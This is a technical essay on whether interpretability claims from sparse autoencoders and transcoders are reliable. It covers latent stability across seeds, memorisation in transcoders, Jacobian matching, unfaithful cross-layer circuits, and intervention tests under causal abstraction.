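A researcher could train several dictionaries and make claims only about the latents that appear in all or nearly all of them. Barez and colleagues recommend reporting stability across seeds alongside reconstruction error, although the extra runs require more computation. Gerasimov and colleagues' results also support relying on stable latents, because those latents accounted for most of their dictionaries' performance.

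Recurrence can also reveal a failure that description scores do not. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on an untrained GPT-2 with random weights. Language models could still write high-scoring descriptions of the latents, but the share of stable latents fell sharply.

But a latent can recur because every run has the same bias. If the loss favours a single latent for "red square" when the network uses "red" and "square" separately, it will favour that latent whatever the seed. More stable SAEs can also be less accurate. With about 62 active latents, Gerasimov and colleagues' SAEs with an L1 penalty had almost no unstable latents (0.3%), but they explained only 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for TopK SAEs with 64 active. A similarity threshold of 0.7 is also loose, since it counts two vectors about 45° apart as the same latent. Recurrence would be stronger evidence if the recurring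 latents also matched something in the network, such as its neurons. The next section discusses this comparison for transcoders.

The researcher also can't infer from a list of recurring latents what the layer ignores. The latent for Supreme Court citations, for example, might be missing from the list even if the layer represents them.

### Moving the claim to a subspace or a family

In the circle example, both researchers could say that the layer's outputs fill a certain plane, without mentioning the three directions. Hu and colleagues cite the reproducible subspaces as a case where an explanation is stable at a higher level than the individual latent.

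However, the claim that a latent lies in a subspace rules out little when the subspace is large. Gerasimov and colleagues estimated that the unstable latents effectively fill 59–65% of the dimensions in the whole space. Finding several small subspaces, each with its own subject, would be more informative.

Two dictionaries can also differ on a family of related latents. Suppose a layer writes f for any text about fruit and adds g if the fruit is an apple, where f and g are perpendicular vectors of length one. One dictionary has the latents f and g, and another has f and g − 2f. On a text about apples, the first gives f + g and the second gives 3f + (g − 2f), which is the same vector. The two apple latents have a cosine similarity of only 0.45, so a rule that matches latents by direction would treat them as different. But they are active on exactly the same texts, and the two researchers could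 agree on that. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, use the general form of this equation to argue that when one feature always accompanies another, the data may determine when each is active but not its exact direction.

Families can also arise when a dictionary grows. Bussmann and Leask found a weekday latent in their smallest SAE that was close to the average of the latents for individual days in a much larger one. A reader of their post asked whether such latents are distinct alternatives or corners of one subspace, and suggested checking how often they are active together. A researcher could claim a family of seven features if they rarely are, but claims about the subspace are better if activations usually contain a mixture of them.

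### Treating each run as a partial sample

Two researchers can report different latents without contradicting each other if each claims that their latents are *among* the network's features, without claiming that the list is complete. Unlike the claim about subspaces, this one is true only if each latent is a real feature, so it could be false.

Peng and colleagues develop this reading furthest. They assume that every activation vector is a sparse sum of features from one large set of "atomic" features. They prove that, under certain conditions, a dictionary too small to hold the whole set still recovers the most common ones. A feature is recovered if it occurs often enough compared with the combined frequency of all the features that don't fit in the dictionary. A bigger dictionary therefore also recovers less common features, provided the number of active latents is right.

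They tested three predictions on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector:

- Latents in a small dictionary should persist in larger ones. About 70% of the directions in dictionaries with 4,096 latents had a match in all five larger sizes, up to 131,072.
- Dictionaries trained on different texts should overlap. They shared 26–59% of their directions. Principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the directions along which data vary most, gave 15% at most.
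- A large enough dictionary should contain both general and specific features. On labelled sets of word beginnings, places and species, latents matched the labels best at the two largest sizes, for both broad and narrow categories.

These results are hard to explain if dictionaries divide up the space arbitrarily, but they don't show that the latents left unmatched between seeds are also real features. The theorem's guarantee covers only frequently active features. Two runs of the same size should agree on those, so rare latents should cause most of the disagreement. Song and colleagues' figures fit this prediction. Paulo and Belrose's fit less well, since a fair number of their unshared latents were active more often than latents found in every run.

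Paulo and Belrose's study also allows a rough check on the sampling idea. They trained nine SAEs, and about 35% of the latents in a typical run had no match in any of the other eight. If every feature were equally likely to appear in a run, a latent with a 42% chance of a match in one other run would have only about a 1% chance of no match in any of the eight (0.58⁸). So the runs don't sample all features with equal probability. Some features may appear in almost every run, while the rest come from a very long list of rare ones. But a long enough list could fit almost any result, so this explanation needs tests that it could fail.

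Song and colleagues trained SAEs on artificial data, where the true features are known. With 80 latents for 800 features, the latents' average similarity to the true features was 0.75, and their similarity between runs was 0.60. Runs that had each learned a different subset of the true features would differ from each other but still match the true features closely, so the latents seem to have been partly blends of features. With 160 latents for 80 features, the similarity to the true features was 0.95, but between runs it was only 0.77, because different runs used the spare latents differently. Two runs can disagree because their dictionaries are too small or because they are too large, and in a real model nobody knows the right size. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, call this the granularity problem.

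Another way to test which latents are basic is to describe them as mixtures of other latents. Peng and colleagues did this for small dictionaries, using latents from their largest one. A "transform" latent in a small dictionary mixed mathematical transformations, electrical transformers and the Transformers toy robots. Leask and colleagues did the reverse, describing latents in a large dictionary as mixtures of simpler ones. If their "Einstein" latent is a combination of simpler features, larger dictionaries sometimes combine features as well as adding ones that smaller dictionaries missed. However, the simpler parts accounted for only 55% of the variance in the large dictionary's directions, so "Einstein" may also have a component of its own. Neither analysis can show which latents the network uses as units. To find out, researchers would have to check whether later layers respond to the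 parts separately.

The most direct test would be to repeat Bussmann and Leask's experiment with two seeds instead of two dictionary sizes, adding the unmatched latents from one run, unchanged, to the other run's dictionary. Most of these latents should reduce the second run's error if they are features it missed, and increase the error if they are only another way of dividing up a region it already covers. Another test would be to look for the same latents in a much larger dictionary trained from a third seed. Rare but real features should turn up there more often than they did in a second run of the original size, while accidents of one run's starting weights should not.

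## Claims about mechanism that cannot both be true

B and C give the same output as the two-neuron layer on every surname. Suppose their researchers also make claims about mechanism, meaning how the layer gets from its input to its output. B's researcher says the layer responds to x₁ and x₂ separately and then adds the two responses. C's researcher says the layer adds x₁ and x₂ first and then responds to the total.

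Derivatives, which measure how much the output changes when an input changes slightly, don't distinguish B from C on the surname data. At (2, 1), raising either entry by 0.1 adds 0.1·v to the output of the layer, of B and of C. To find a difference, the researchers need an input with a negative entry. A word with strong signs of being Polish and some signs of not being English could give (2, −1).

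| | Layer | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output on (2, 1) | 3v | 3v | 3v |
| Change in output per unit of x₁ and per unit of x₂, at (2, 1) | v and v | v and v | v and v |
| Output on (2, −1) | 2v | 2v | v |
| Change in output per unit of x₁ and per unit of x₂, at (2, −1) | v and 0 | v and 0 | v and v |
| Output on (1, 1) after silencing the first neuron or its counterpart | v | v | C has no counterpart |

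On the input (2, −1), the layer's second neuron is inactive, but C subtracts the −1 from the total. If both researchers meant their claims to cover this input, the claims can't both be true, and C's is false.

The last row of the table describes an intervention that silences the first neuron. Silencing B's first latent has exactly the same effect. C has only one latent, and removing it leaves nothing. Halving that latent does leave v on (1, 1), but the match fails on other inputs such as (3, 1), where the layer without its first neuron writes v and C at half strength writes 2v.

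Real dictionaries can conflict in the same way when two researchers describe the same target and each extends her claim to inputs or interventions she didn't use to train her dictionary. If the claims then predict results that differ by more than their tolerances allow, at least one is false. Researchers often extend their claims without noticing. For example, someone who says that a latent explains why a model gave an answer usually implies that changing the latent's counterpart in the network would change the answer.

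### A transcoder that memorises one input

C went wrong because the surname data had no negative entries. Olah's toy model shows that a transcoder can also learn the wrong mechanism even for inputs it sees in training. Olah presents this work as an informal note and asks readers to have low confidence in its claims.

The layer in the toy model takes the absolute value of each entry of its input, using two neurons per entry:

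yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

In most of the training inputs, each entry is either zero or a random number between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on these inputs recovers the layer's neurons almost exactly. Olah then added a special input, p, which has a 1 in each of its first three entries and zeros elsewhere, and repeated it until it made up 5% of the data. The transcoder now learned a latent for p itself, which adds this to the output:

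p·ReLU(λ·(p·x) − b)

Here λ and b are numbers set by training. Nothing in the layer corresponds to this latent, because the layer treats p like any other input. The latent exists because of the sparsity penalty, since a transcoder that copied the layer would need three active latents on p and this one needs only one. The three latents that would otherwise respond to p had shifted the directions they read, so p no longer activated them. When Olah varied the frequency of p and the strength of the sparsity penalty, the amount of memorisation depended on the product of the two.

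Suppose λ is 1, b is 2, and no other latent is active near p. On p, the latent's activation is 3 − 2 = 1, so the transcoder's output equals the layer's. If the first entry drops from 1 to 0.9, the layer's first three outputs become (0.9, 1, 1), but the transcoder's become (0.9, 0.9, 0.9). Anyone using this transcoder to explain the layer would wrongly conclude that the first input affects the second and third outputs.

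A transcoder can have understandable latents and a low error and still compute the output differently from the network. An SAE is less exposed to this problem. Olah points out that any set of understandable vectors that add up to the activations is a legitimate account of what the activations contain, even if it is a poor guide to how the network computes with them.

### Matching the Jacobian

The Jacobian collects all of a layer's derivatives in one matrix, with a row for each output and a column for each input. For the first three entries at p, the two Jacobians in this example are:

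- layer: (1, 0, 0; 0, 1, 0; 0, 0, 1)
- transcoder: (1, 1, 1; 1, 1, 1; 1, 1, 1)

Olah's proposed remedy, Jacobian matching, adds the squared difference between the two Jacobians to the transcoder's loss:

‖J_MLP − J_TC‖²

For the matrices above, this adds 6 to the loss, one for each cell where they differ. Computing the full Jacobian of a large layer would take too much compute, so the method compares how the layer and the transcoder respond to small random changes in the input. The average squared difference between the responses is proportional to the squared difference between the Jacobians. In the toy model, the extra term removed the latent for p, but the latents for the three entries still read slightly shifted directions.

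Olah gives two reasons for caution. First, a transcoder could satisfy the new term with latents that have very large weights and very negative offsets. These latents would have large derivatives but would barely activate, so they would incur little sparsity penalty. Second, a perfect match may be the wrong goal if the layer uses superposition. If a concept is spread over ten neurons that also represent other concepts, we should expect the Jacobian to have one large component for that concept and nine small ones for the others, and a sparse description should leave out the small ones.

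C provides a third reason, because its Jacobian equals the layer's at every input with two positive entries. Jacobian matching on surnames with such inputs would therefore add nothing to C's loss. The method can correct a transcoder only where the transcoder's derivatives are wrong on the training data. To rule out C, the training data would have to include inputs like (2, −1).

### Cross-layer transcoders that skip a step

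Olah notes that an ordinary transcoder has limited room to go wrong, because it has to match the real layer's output after a single nonlinear step. Similarly, someone who had to reproduce a sorting program's memory after every step would probably end up with the same program. A cross-layer transcoder has more room to go wrong, because a latent that reads at one layer can write to the outputs of later layers.

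In *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, Lange, Dearstyne and colleagues (2026) tested this on a network whose weights they set by hand. It takes four inputs, a, b, c and d, each either 1 or −1, and works out whether a differs from b *and* c differs from d. The first layer has four neurons:

- e = ReLU(a − b − 1)
- f = ReLU(b − a − 1)
- g = ReLU(c − d − 1)
- h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

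The second layer has one neuron, i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1), which is 1 when both pairs differ and 0 otherwise. Each of the nine quantities has its own direction in the residual stream.

A cross-layer transcoder and a set of ordinary per-layer transcoders, trained on all 16 possible inputs, both reconstructed every output perfectly. The per-layer transcoder for the second layer learned to read e, f, g and h, as the real neuron does. The cross-layer transcoder learned no active latents at the second layer. Its eight working latents all read the original inputs. Four each activate on one of the four combinations for which the answer is yes, and write the answer directly into the second layer's output. The other four activate when a pair doesn't differ, and cancel the corresponding outputs.

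The two kinds of transcoder support incompatible claims about where i comes from. On the input (1, −1, 1, −1), e, g and i are all 1. If an experimenter sets e to zero between the first and second layers, the real neuron receives 1 − 1 = 0, so i drops to 0. On the cross-layer account, i comes directly from the original inputs, so it should stay at 1. Lange and colleagues report that cutting the connection between the two layers does break the model, so the cross-layer account is false.

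They also explain why training favours a single latent that skips the intermediate steps over several latents that follow them. Once a latent is active at the first layer, training penalises it little or not at all for writing to later layers. A TopK transcoder counts it as one latent however many layers it writes to. Other versions penalise the length of the vectors it writes, but they usually join these end to end and measure the length of the result. A latent that writes a vector of length one at each of nine layers then has a penalty of √9 = 3, whereas nine separate latents would have a total penalty of 9. Lange and colleagues suggest adding up the lengths layer by layer instead, but had not tested this. A reader who had tried it on the Qwen 3 models saw little change in how the active latents were spread across layers.

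The same bias can appear without transcoders. Some researchers explain a behaviour by pruning, which means removing a network's connections until only those the behaviour needs remain. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* replicates a published pruning method and gives four lines of evidence that the resulting circuits are unfaithful, even though they are small and perform the task well. It warns against judging explanations by size and performance alone. Those two criteria would favour C over B on the surname data.

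### Two accounts of a software licence

Lange and colleagues also looked for the effect in real language models. In GPT-2 small, their cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active latents at the first layer as at later ones. Per-layer transcoders trained the same way had similar numbers at every layer. In Google's Gemma 2 2B, nearly all of the cross-layer transcoder's contribution to the top prediction came from the first two layers, while the contribution from per-layer transcoders grew steadily with depth.

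Their most detailed case is the MIT licence, a standard software licence that many models have memorised. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", Gemma 2 2B predicts "sell". The per-layer transcoders suggest that general-purpose circuits for lists of present-tense verbs produce much of this prediction, with a small correction for the memorised text. The cross-layer transcoder suggests a lookup from the words of the licence to the answer, with no contribution from general knowledge about verbs. These accounts conflict if each is a claim about how the model makes this prediction, because the second rules out a contribution that the first includes.

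Lange and colleagues' experiments favour the per-layer account. Of 20 new prompts that contained lists of present-tense verbs, 11 activated the verb latents where expected, and none of 20 control prompts did. Steering the latents in the negative direction made the model predict "selling" instead of "sell", and it had the same effect on a made-up licence that the model could not have memorised. But steering along a direction may change a model's output even if the model doesn't normally use that direction on that prompt. A more informative test would be to remove only what the latents write on that prompt and see whether "sell" becomes less likely.

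They acknowledge that nobody knows the true mechanism in Gemma. The model may use a lookup, in which case the intermediate step is an artifact of the per-layer transcoders. The toy model shows that a cross-layer transcoder can skip a real step, but not how often this happens in large models, where a lookup table for every possible input might be impossible.

### Transcoder latents that copy neurons

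Per-layer transcoders need testing too, and Shabalin and Piotrowski tested 13 of them by comparing their latents with the layer's own neurons. The transcoders are for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Neurons in these models are gated, meaning that each one's activation is the product of two weighted sums of the input, one of which first passes through a ReLU-like function. A neuron responds approximately to the sum of its two reading directions when its activation is strongly positive, and to their difference when it is strongly negative, so Shabalin and Piotrowski count each neuron as two features.

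A latent counted as a copy of a neuron if its read and write directions both had a cosine similarity above 0.7 (0.6 in some analyses) with the neuron's corresponding directions. The copies formed a distinct cluster in most of the transcoders. In the later half of each model, they made up 4% to 31% of the dictionary but 14% to 59% of the activations. Across a whole dictionary, they were active more than ten times as often as other latents.

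Some published findings about latents may be findings about neurons. Researchers at Anthropic found latents in Claude 3.5 Haiku that track the model's position in a line of text, which helps it predict line breaks. Shabalin and Piotrowski found eight clear latents of this kind at one layer of Gemma 3 4B, and seven of them followed the pattern of a single neuron.

They then asked whether the latents describe how the layer responds to small changes in its input. Each active latent contributes one simple matrix to the transcoder's Jacobian, the product of the vector it writes and the vector it reads. They added these matrices up and measured the cosine similarity between the total and the MLP's own Jacobian. At layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the results were:

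| Latents included | Similarity to the MLP's Jacobian |
|---|---|
| All active latents | about 0.3 |
| Copies of neurons only | about 0.3 |
| All the others | about 0.05 |

The transcoder could not have reached a similarity of 1, because about 50 active latents can't reproduce every component of a Jacobian with thousands of rows and columns. But in the later layers of the six Gemma transcoders tested this way, using only the most active neurons gave a similarity 0.1 to 0.2 higher than using the transcoder. The other latents' score of 0.05 is well above the roughly 0.0004 typical of random matrices of this size, so they carry some information about the layer, but they add almost nothing to what the copies already supply.

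This result counts against the claim that the remaining latents show how the layer computes its output, but not against response claims, such as that a particular latent is active on the phrase "social security". It also covers only derivatives on ordinary text. Shabalin and Piotrowski say that they didn't test whether the transcoders predict the effects of interventions, and, as C shows, a transcoder can pass a test of derivatives and still predict those effects wrongly.

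### Which transcoder latents recur

Shabalin and Piotrowski also checked whether the latents that copy neurons are the ones that recur across training runs. They trained pairs of TopK transcoders at five sizes, with only the seed differing within each pair, and counted a latent as recurring if the other run had a latent that read and wrote similar directions. The table gives the share of latents that recurred, calculated from their counts.

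| Latents in the transcoder | Copies of neurons that recurred | Other latents that recurred |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 94% | 9% |
| 65,000 | 94% | 6% |
| 128,000 | 94% | 5% |
| 256,000 | 89% | 3% |
| 1 million | 91% | 1% |

Making the dictionary 32 times larger only raised the number of recurring latents from 9,800 to 22,000. The layer has 10,240 neurons, which the paper counts as 20,480 potential features, so the largest transcoder had about as many recurring latents as the layer has potential features.

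The result depends on the kind of transcoder. In a JumpReLU transcoder with 262,000 latents, about 67,000 latents recurred and only about 13,000 were copies of neurons. The paper does not explain the tens of thousands that were stable without matching any neuron. They might correspond to combinations of neurons that the layer uses, or they might recur because every run has the same bias. The abstract's claim that only the copies correspond stably to something in the MLP is too strong if it is meant to cover JumpReLU transcoders.

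The starting weights also affect which latents a researcher finds. In the TopK transcoders, latents that didn't copy a neuron typically kept a cosine similarity of about 0.5 with their random starting directions, while the copies had moved away from theirs completely. Most of the active latents in the JumpReLU transcoder also moved a long way. When Shabalin and Piotrowski started the latents' reading directions at the neurons' own, the share that ended up at least loosely aligned with a neuron rose from 11% to 92%, and training reached the same loss faster. So the loss doesn't determine whether the latents resemble the neurons. In Korznikov and colleagues' story model, the neurons are the right answer by construction, but nobody knows whether they are the right answer in Gemma.

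Across models, neurons with a trained linear correction did better than transcoders on predictions but not on FVU. Further correction terms reduced the neurons' error without improving the predictions. Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that some of what transcoders capture doesn't matter to the model's behaviour. But they trained the correction partly to preserve the model's predictions and used the transcoders as published. The same mismatch made the first comparison between VPD and transcoders unfair. On a measure of how completely a traced circuit accounts for the model's output, Google's published transcoders did better than the neurons at the usual sizes of 10 to 100 parts per token.

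Their evidence on cross-layer transcoders is consistent with Lange and colleagues' argument. In two public transcoders, the more a latent wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any neuron at the layer where it read, with correlations from −0.59 to −0.93. They call this result preliminary, and it is only suggestive, because a latent that represented a computation spread across several layers would show the same pattern.

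### Removing the latents for addition

Shabalin and Piotrowski ran their intervention test on a case where the answer was already known. Feucht and colleagues had traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in one MLP layer. These neurons write into a 16-dimensional subspace, and setting them to zero makes the model much worse at adding.

From a transcoder with 131,072 latents, Shabalin and Piotrowski selected the 87 that write most strongly into this subspace, using the same cut-off they had used to select the neurons. Of these, 63 were closely aligned with neurons and 24 were not. They removed a latent by subtracting its contribution from the real layer's output and measured how often the model added correctly.

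| Removed | Accuracy at addition |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 94.3% |
| The 28 neurons | 23.6% |
| All 87 latents | 30.6% |
| The 63 aligned latents | 75.2% |
| The 24 other latents | No noticeable change |

They conclude that the aligned latents have the causal effect and that the other 24 are probably artefacts of incomplete training. The accuracy figures don't fit this very well. If the 24 had no effect, removing all 87 latents should leave accuracy near 75.2%, the level after removing only the 63 aligned ones. Instead, it falls to 30.6%. The 24 seem to matter once the others are gone, perhaps because they write part of the same information, which is enough to support addition only when the rest is missing. Parameter decomposition requires that unneeded parts be removable in any combination, but this rule wouldn't settle the matter because it always leaves the needed parts switched on.

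The experiment shows that the combined output of these 87 latents matters for addition. It is weaker evidence that they are the right units, because another set of latents whose vectors had the same sum would give the same 30.6%, even if the individual vectors were different.

### How flexible maps weaken intervention tests

An intervention changes the network, but the claim being tested is usually about an algorithm or a dictionary, so the researcher needs a map between states of the network and values in the algorithm or dictionary. Causal abstraction formalizes this idea. An algorithm describes a network correctly if there is a map under which changing any of the algorithm's variables and making the corresponding change in the network always give corresponding results.

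*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under reasonable assumptions, any network can be mapped to any algorithm if there are no restrictions on the map. Every claim would then pass the test, so passing it would not be evidence for a claim.

The two-neuron layer shows how a map can do too much of the work. Call the neurons' activations h₁ and h₂. Suppose someone claims that the layer first calculates the total evidence t and the Polish share s, and then writes t·v. Her map is

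t = h₁ + h₂ and s = h₁/(h₁ + h₂)

and to translate back, h₁ = s·t and h₂ = (1 − s)·t. On the input (1, 1), t is 2 and s is ½. If she changes t to 3 and keeps s the same, the map tells her to set both neurons to 1½, and the layer writes 3v, as she predicted. If she changes s to 1 and keeps t at 2, the map tells her to set the neurons to 2 and 0, and the layer writes 2v, again as predicted. Every intervention of this kind succeeds whenever there is some evidence to share out. But nothing in the layer divides one number by another, and the only division takes place in her map. A more powerful map could recover the input from the network's state, run an entirely different algorithm, and then choose whichever network state gives the output that the algorithm predicts.

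Most researchers use linear maps, which would exclude the Polish share. Sutter and colleagues point out that this choice rests on an assumption about how models store information, and that the assumption doesn't follow from causal abstraction. Without that assumption, we have no principled way to weigh a map's complexity against its accuracy.

A linear map doesn't exclude C either, because C's single latent can correspond to the total, h₁ + h₂. On the surname data, changing this total from 2 to 3 makes the layer write 3v, as C predicts, whichever neuron supplies the extra activation. C passes every test of this kind and fails only when a single neuron is silenced or an entry is made negative. So an intervention test that changes only the quantities in a claim about mechanism can fail to show that the claim is false.

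### What matching behaviour leaves open

Comparing outputs without intervening is weaker still. Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that if two mechanisms always give the same output in tests, a standard based on outputs has to count them as equally faithful, even if the readable parts of one correspond to nothing in the other.

Šekrst and Geld think that interventions do better, citing Anthropic's work on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model answers "Austin", and a latent for Texas is active along the way. When the researchers suppressed that latent and put in one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The latents belonged to a transcoder, but the answer came from the original model. If the transcoder misdescribed the computation, its predictions would tend to fail in the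 original model, so the test is partly independent of the transcoder. Šekrst and Geld add that this reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because the researchers still used the transcoder's latents to choose what to change.

Testing on new inputs helps too, but it doesn't replace interventions. A reader of Lange and colleagues' post suggested running the toy network on values other than 1 and −1 to see whether the cross-layer transcoder still gave the right outputs. The reader said that unfaithfulness matters only when it leads to wrong predictions on unfamiliar data. Lange agreed that the test was worth doing but thought that faithfulness requires more. Two programs could multiply any pair of numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in schools, and comparing their answers would not reveal that they work differently.

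We could tell them apart by changing an intermediate step. In repeated addition, changing the running total halfway through changes the final answer by the same amount. The school method has no such running total. If two accounts also implied the same results for every intervention of this kind, researchers would have nothing left to test and should ask whether they disagree only about words.

### Making the tests harder to pass

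Making the map part of the claim partly solves the problem with flexible maps. For example, "The layer computes the total, as a linear function of its neurons' activations" is true, but the same claim about the Polish share is false. Researchers comparing two accounts should allow the same kind of map for both, since a more flexible map gives an account an unfair advantage. They can also try that kind of map on an algorithm they know to be wrong. If the wrong algorithm passes, passing is poor evidence for the right one.

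Researchers can also choose the interventions and write down the predicted results before running the experiment. Barez and colleagues report growing calls for interpretability claims to be falsifiable and reproducible, and a prediction made in advance helps with both. In the addition experiment, a researcher who believed the 24 unaligned latents were artefacts would have had to predict an accuracy of about 75% after the removal of all 87 latents, and the result of 30.6% would have counted against her claim. Without that prediction, it's easy to report the 30.6% as a success for the aligned latents.

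The interventions should include some that can't be described in the terms of one of the accounts, such as silencing a single neuron in the two-neuron layer. C's researcher must predict the result if she claims that the layer responds to the total as a single unit, but not if she claims only that C matches the layer's outputs.

Tests on unfamiliar inputs are the easiest to run. Researchers can search for inputs on which two transcoders' outputs differ most, run the layer on those inputs, and see which transcoder's output is closer to the layer's. For B and C, any such search over pairs of numbers would quickly find inputs with one positive and one negative entry.

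The difficulty with this approach is deciding which inputs to include. A search over all possible vectors may return some that no text could produce. A researcher who cares about the model's behaviour on real text can reasonably ignore errors on those vectors, but not if her claim is about what the layer computes, because the layer computes something on them too. A sensible compromise is to search only the vectors that the rest of the model can produce from text, including unusual text and text in other languages. If x₂ is never negative on any text, C's prediction for (2, −1) is still wrong about the layer, but the error is irrelevant to the model's behaviour on text. The single-neuron intervention would still distinguish C from B, and the difference would matter to anyone who planned to edit the layer to recognise only English surnames.
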